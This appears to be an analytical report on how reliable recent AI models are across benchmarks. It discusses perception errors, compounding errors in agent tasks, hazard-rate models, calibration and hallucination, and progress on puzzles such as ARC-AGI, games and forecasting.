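Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to it. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In 173 of 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

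Extra reasoning helped little with perception. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is what one would expect if the model's encoding of the picture loses the detail before reasoning begins.

Across the whole test, reasoning mainly made the models more consistent. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could already solve at least one question in 99% of families. At its highest effort, its score for getting all 16 attempts right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%.

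Other errors were unrelated to pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the actual question. The smallest models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different answer.

### What the test can't tell us

People answered 90.8% of the final seed questions correctly, usually in about a minute. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single attempt, even though the questions had been filtered in people's favour. A seed question stayed in only if at least three of four people solved it, so the human score could not fall below 75%. Before this filtering, people scored 80.3%.

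Nobody asked people the same question four times or gave them the variants, so there is no human score for whole families. A person who made independent errors 9.2% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because someone who has understood a question is likely to get it right again. Still, the test gives no reason to think the best models are less reliable than people on these questions overall.

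In one comparison of people and AI models across 19 kinds of question, the models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

The error rates don't carry over to everyday use, because the test includes only questions that some model from mid-2026 got wrong at least once. This selection also affects the 73% figure, which is a share of the errors on these questions. Most of the tested models are newer than the questions, so their own failures did not determine the selection. But three of the seven models used for filtering came from Anthropic, three from Google and one from OpenAI. The test may therefore contain more questions that Claude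 and Gemini models struggle with, which would make OpenAI's models rank higher than they should.

### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound in an agent's work, as they do in a robot's household chores. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Catching mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them does as well as one that gets 99.9% of its steps right.

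Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Suppose that an agent's risk of failing, called the hazard, is the same in every minute. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is the length at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8, which is 0.32 *h*, or about a third of the 50% horizon.

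The data fit this only roughly, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a gap of about fivefold rather than threefold. Ord judged that the formula matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number, but he did not test the fit formally.

A constant hazard fits people much worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they should have completed about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the figures may mix people of very different skill.

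### Does the risk change during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible formula:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Estimates of κ were around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people.

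The choice of formula hardly matters near the 50% horizon but matters a great deal for high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the three curves imply the following:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon five times shorter | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Falling hazard, κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

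Existing data can't settle which is right. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So nobody knows how long a task people can safely hand to an AI system when it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves do not even show that the hazard falls. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that it has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one. Its overall success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 36.5% on three-hour tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third. But the hazard within each task is constant. The overall rate falls because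 almost all of the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's attempts at a task in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard after taking this into account. The hazard seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, but this result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times.

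The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on that. Two open-weight reasoning models did a chain of small calculations, each time multiplying the previous result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task had 48 steps. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task than on a 48-step task.

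The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. Multiplying the success rates of short tasks can therefore overestimate the success rate on a long one. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway result and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task, so splitting long work into parts may help if something can check the result after each part.

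In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues found another reason why steps get harder. They gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Models made more mistakes when the preceding text already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

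### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents also vary when they repeat the same job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent gets the same outcome, whether it takes a similar path, and whether it uses similar amounts of money and computation. An agent that always succeeds but works differently each time is still hard to audit, and one with unpredictable costs is hard to budget for. Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy, according to the summary of the paper's findings in *Humanity's First Exam*.

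In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed in at least one of five runs, but only 12 passed in all five. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as a success. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks, and results on the typical task hardly changed. The amount of variation also depended on the agent. On the same 50 tasks, results differed between runs on 18% of tasks for an agent based on a GPT model and 46% for one based on Claude Sonnet. But separate runs with Sonnet on the larger set of 87 tasks that included these 50 gave only 25%, so these estimates also vary between experiments.

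An agent can be reliable at one kind of decision but not another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks in which they had to decide whether to go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic when it should have stopped and steadier when it should have gone ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the tasks that called for stopping, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 (the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts) equalled its pass@3 (the share it passed at least once). Equal scores can also reflect consistent failure. On 18 tasks that called for a change of course, one agent never succeeded, so both its scores were zero.

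### Confident mistakes

An unreliable system does less harm if it signals when it is unsure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, only 4% of the models' wrong answers avoided committing to a definite response. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they answered correctly, so it is unclear whether a hedge from Anthropic's models is a useful warning.

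A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) why even a calibrated model will state falsehoods. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen them to know them. If many birthdays occur only once in the training data, many others probably don't occur at all, and statisticians can estimate how many are missing from how many occur once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

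That holds for a model that always answers. It could say that it doesn't know, but the usual grading discourages this. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing, so even a wild guess is worth making. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and charging for mistakes accordingly:

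penalty = t / (1 − t)

When *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it would score better by abstaining. A model that is 75% sure would break even.

OpenAI's figures for two small models on the factual test SimpleQA show how much abstaining can change:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
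| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was only two points lower than o4-mini's, and it made about a third as many errors, so it must have been fairly good at identifying which questions it would get wrong. Both models date from 2025, and the questions were chosen to be hard.

Current error rates depend heavily on the task. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers 2.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 31.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Error rates can be much higher on obscure facts, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 57.9% on the successor to SimpleQA suggests, though it may have declined to guess on some of the questions it missed.

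The argument about rare facts does not apply to miscounting or faulty arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. Declining to answer could still prevent some of these errors, but only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. If it does not warn that an answer may be wrong, a user can ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree. Repeating the question would have exposed GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent counts of the coloured rings, but not its misreading of "cirto", which was the same every time.

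## Which earlier weaknesses have gone, and what removed them?

Within a year or two, several failures that researchers once took for basic limits have become rare in the leading models. The best-known example is letter counting, which models now manage by spelling the word out or running code. Failures that researchers measured carefully are more useful to study, because we can compare the original score with a later one and ask what changed. The cause matters because better reasoning should also help with many tasks nobody has tested, while training aimed at one test may help only with that test.

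### School problems with altered details

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. To test whether models understood the problems or only recognised them, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. But the drop was often small, and only 0.1 points for GPT-4o. Critics argued that several of the differences were not statistically significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this follows from the critics' assumptions.

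Irrelevant remarks hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | Up to two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
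| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. They also doubted that more data would help. When they trained a small model on 10,000 problems that each had one extra condition, it got worse at problems that had two.

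The paper's table suggests that reasoning before answering helped. Extra conditions did not lower the score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, and irrelevant remarks lowered it less than half as much as they lowered GPT-4o's. But reasoning was not enough by itself, since the smaller o1-mini also reasoned before answering and its score fell almost as much as GPT-4o's.

The nearest current equivalent is *Humanity's First Exam*, which also asks easy questions in several variants. On its mathematical and algorithmic questions, more reasoning made Gemini 4 Carbon almost perfectly consistent, so longer reasoning, and the reinforcement learning that makes it useful, probably removed most of this weakness. But models on that test still sometimes solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one they were given.

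### Puzzles that collapse with size

A year later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) argued that reasoning models had a limit of their own. It tested them on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and eight take 255.

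Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five discs and almost never with eight or more. The other models and puzzles showed similar collapses. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

In another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions had no solution. This can't explain the result, because the models already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

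Critics also blamed the 64,000-token output limit. At roughly ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 discs would not fit. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,600 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 50.

The more telling reply was an experiment in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which asked models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that running one doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

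Carrying out the steps of a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires hundreds of moves without an error. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve five discs 73% of the time, eight discs 8% and nine discs 0.6%, so a small, steady error rate would look like a sudden collapse. But that would not explain why Claude sometimes failed at an earlier move with 12 discs than with 10, or why it made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the river puzzle failures partly a result of gaps in the training data.

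In practice, tools have removed the weakness in long calculations, because an agent can write a program and run it. Without tools, at least some models still have it. In Zhao's experiments this year, small reasoning models still made more mistakes per step when the chain of calculations was longer.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1, the set of coloured-grid puzzles from the jaggedness index example, dates from 2019. Two people who took its private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 has harder grids, but at least two members of the public solved each one. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computation, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task.

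ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder gives the scoring rule for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. These are some of the scores since then on ARC Prize's *Results* page:

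| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
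| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize (2025) attributes progress on the grids first to reasoning models and then to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own solution. On the games, the result depends heavily on the harness that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With this harness, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

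Better memory thus accounts for much of the final score, but the model had to improve first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Even in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored more than a hundred times as high. The table may also mix results from the two harnesses, which would exaggerate the jump between July and September.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they won. But the model cost at least $139 per game, since the $19,000 covered only one part of the 135-game benchmark, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses.

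Practice on similar games may have contributed, since ARC Prize publishes some of them and developers disclose little about their training tasks. The scores come from private games, but a model could still benefit from training on many games of the same kind. Skill with the grids clearly doesn't carry over to the games by itself, since Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves nearly all of the first set but scores 2.6% on the third.

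### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a video game in which the player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding new cards along the way. A poor early choice may lose the game much later. Epoch AI tested models on the game (Chen, 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*). The models had to click on the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help.

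Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that level but only 17% at the hardest setting, where GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and the best human players win an estimated 85%.

The original game is nearly ten years old, so the models were trained on a lot of text about it. Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for the best human players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, but the wins still mean that the models' success doesn't come only from training on text about the game. Better clicking, better planning and better use of long histories could all have contributed, and the win rates don't show how much each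 one did.

The remaining failures look like poor judgment. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a paper in which recent models played the game *Slay the Spire* at its hardest setting. They struggled particularly in the later stages and died because they played too safely.

Practice can remove this weakness. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that knew almost nothing about the game at first and learned by playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. It won 90 of 100 games with one of the game's characters at the hardest setting. It also examines up to 262,000 positions before each move and can only play this game, so it is no substitute for a general-purpose model. But it shows that a system trained by reinforcement learning can win at the hardest setting if it can practise enough.

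### Forecasting

The website Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. They estimate probabilities for questions such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

score = 100 × ln( p_bots / p_professionals )

where each *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the true outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

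| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap fell from 20 points to 0.26, but the 20-point gap was from the bots' worst season. They had been only 8.9 points behind in late 2024 and probably did not get worse over the next six months, so the questions and luck must affect the score a good deal. Still, the gap was much smaller in both 2026 seasons than in any earlier one.

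The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), so we can't tell from it who is better. The professionals answer only a sample of the questions (99 of 297 in the spring, according to Metaculus). In the summer, four professionals finished ahead of every individual bot. The bots' team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Part of the gain comes from better models and part from the software around them, called scaffolding. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that the choice of scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. Good bots combine several forecasts, for example, and their makers improve the instructions by reading the bots' reasoning on past questions. Forecasting takes judgment, but developers can learn from the bots' mistakes because forecasting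 questions eventually have exact answers, unlike a choice between two research proposals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also supports the trend. It reports that AI models now likely forecast as well as superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. But on some questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. Equal scores on those questions may therefore mean only that the models and the superforecasters both stayed close to the market price.

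### Do larger models still fail on easy questions?

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, had improved mainly on hard questions. They tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Users could not rely on the newer models to be error-free at any level of difficulty, even the easiest. The newer models also gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering.

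Later models only partly support this. The strongest models do much better than small ones on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, so models have improved on easy questions too. But even GPT-6.2 Astra almost always gets a few of them wrong, so there is still no level of difficulty at which errors stop. Models also still make confident errors, though GPT-5 thinking mini readily declines hard factual questions, which shows that developers can train models not to answer.

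### From simple errors to lapses of taste

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the study of consultants, thinks that Claude Fable 5.2 is still uneven, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a range of ambitious projects that he gave the model. He calls the model almost an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

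One of Mollick's tests was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Claude built a website covering 35 works, annotated with Auden's own published views. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and he told Claude it had made "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second was a childish game about ringing bells. When asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Claude wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said. It didn't notice any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes of being told.

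Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether the model showed poor taste or he failed to specify what he wanted. He is also a single user choosing his own examples, none of which depends on careful counting in pictures. Fable 5.2's results on *Humanity's First Exam* show that simple errors have become rarer but haven't disappeared.

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work agrees with Mollick's account. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, with one attempt at each and about the same context a new employee would get. The leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results.

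### Are abilities becoming more even?

In the two-test example, the jaggedness index fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that models' abilities are becoming more even. The steady supply of new benchmarks on which models do badly suggests otherwise, but there is reason to distrust that evidence, because people build new benchmarks from tasks that models still fail. Epoch AI says it wants "games where AI systems start out weak" for its tests of learning. ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark to expose weaknesses that the previous one no longer does, and *HumanSightBench* removed questions that models had mastered.

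Suppose a model fails 10% of the questions a benchmark maker thinks of, and the maker keeps only those questions. The model will start with a score near zero. A later model that fails only 1% will also start near zero on a new benchmark made the same way, although it has a tenth as many weaknesses. But the maker will have to try about 50,000 questions to find 500 that the later model fails, compared with about 5,000 for the earlier model. The number of questions rejected because the model answered them correctly would therefore be a better sign of progress than the starting score.

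Newer versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark have also lasted less time. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but AI systems nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 after one year and ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. This shows that developers can now remove a weakness much faster once somebody has defined it. It doesn't prove that weaknesses are getting scarcer, because developers also spend far more on training and know better what to train for.

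Selection can't explain every weakness, though. Epoch AI took its 11 tasks from its ordinary work rather than from a list of known failures, and the models still fell short on judgment. Selection alone also wouldn't explain why models from competing companies have the same weaknesses on tasks that people find easy, such as counting in pictures.

The weaknesses have both shrunk and changed. The best models now match or beat ordinary people on most of the older tests, and the remaining weaknesses more often involve perception, judgment or long physical tasks. The models' abilities may not have become more even, because their strengths have grown too. A model that has stopped miscounting kiwis and started helping to prove famous conjectures has improved at its weakest tasks, but the gap between its weakest and strongest abilities may be as large as before.
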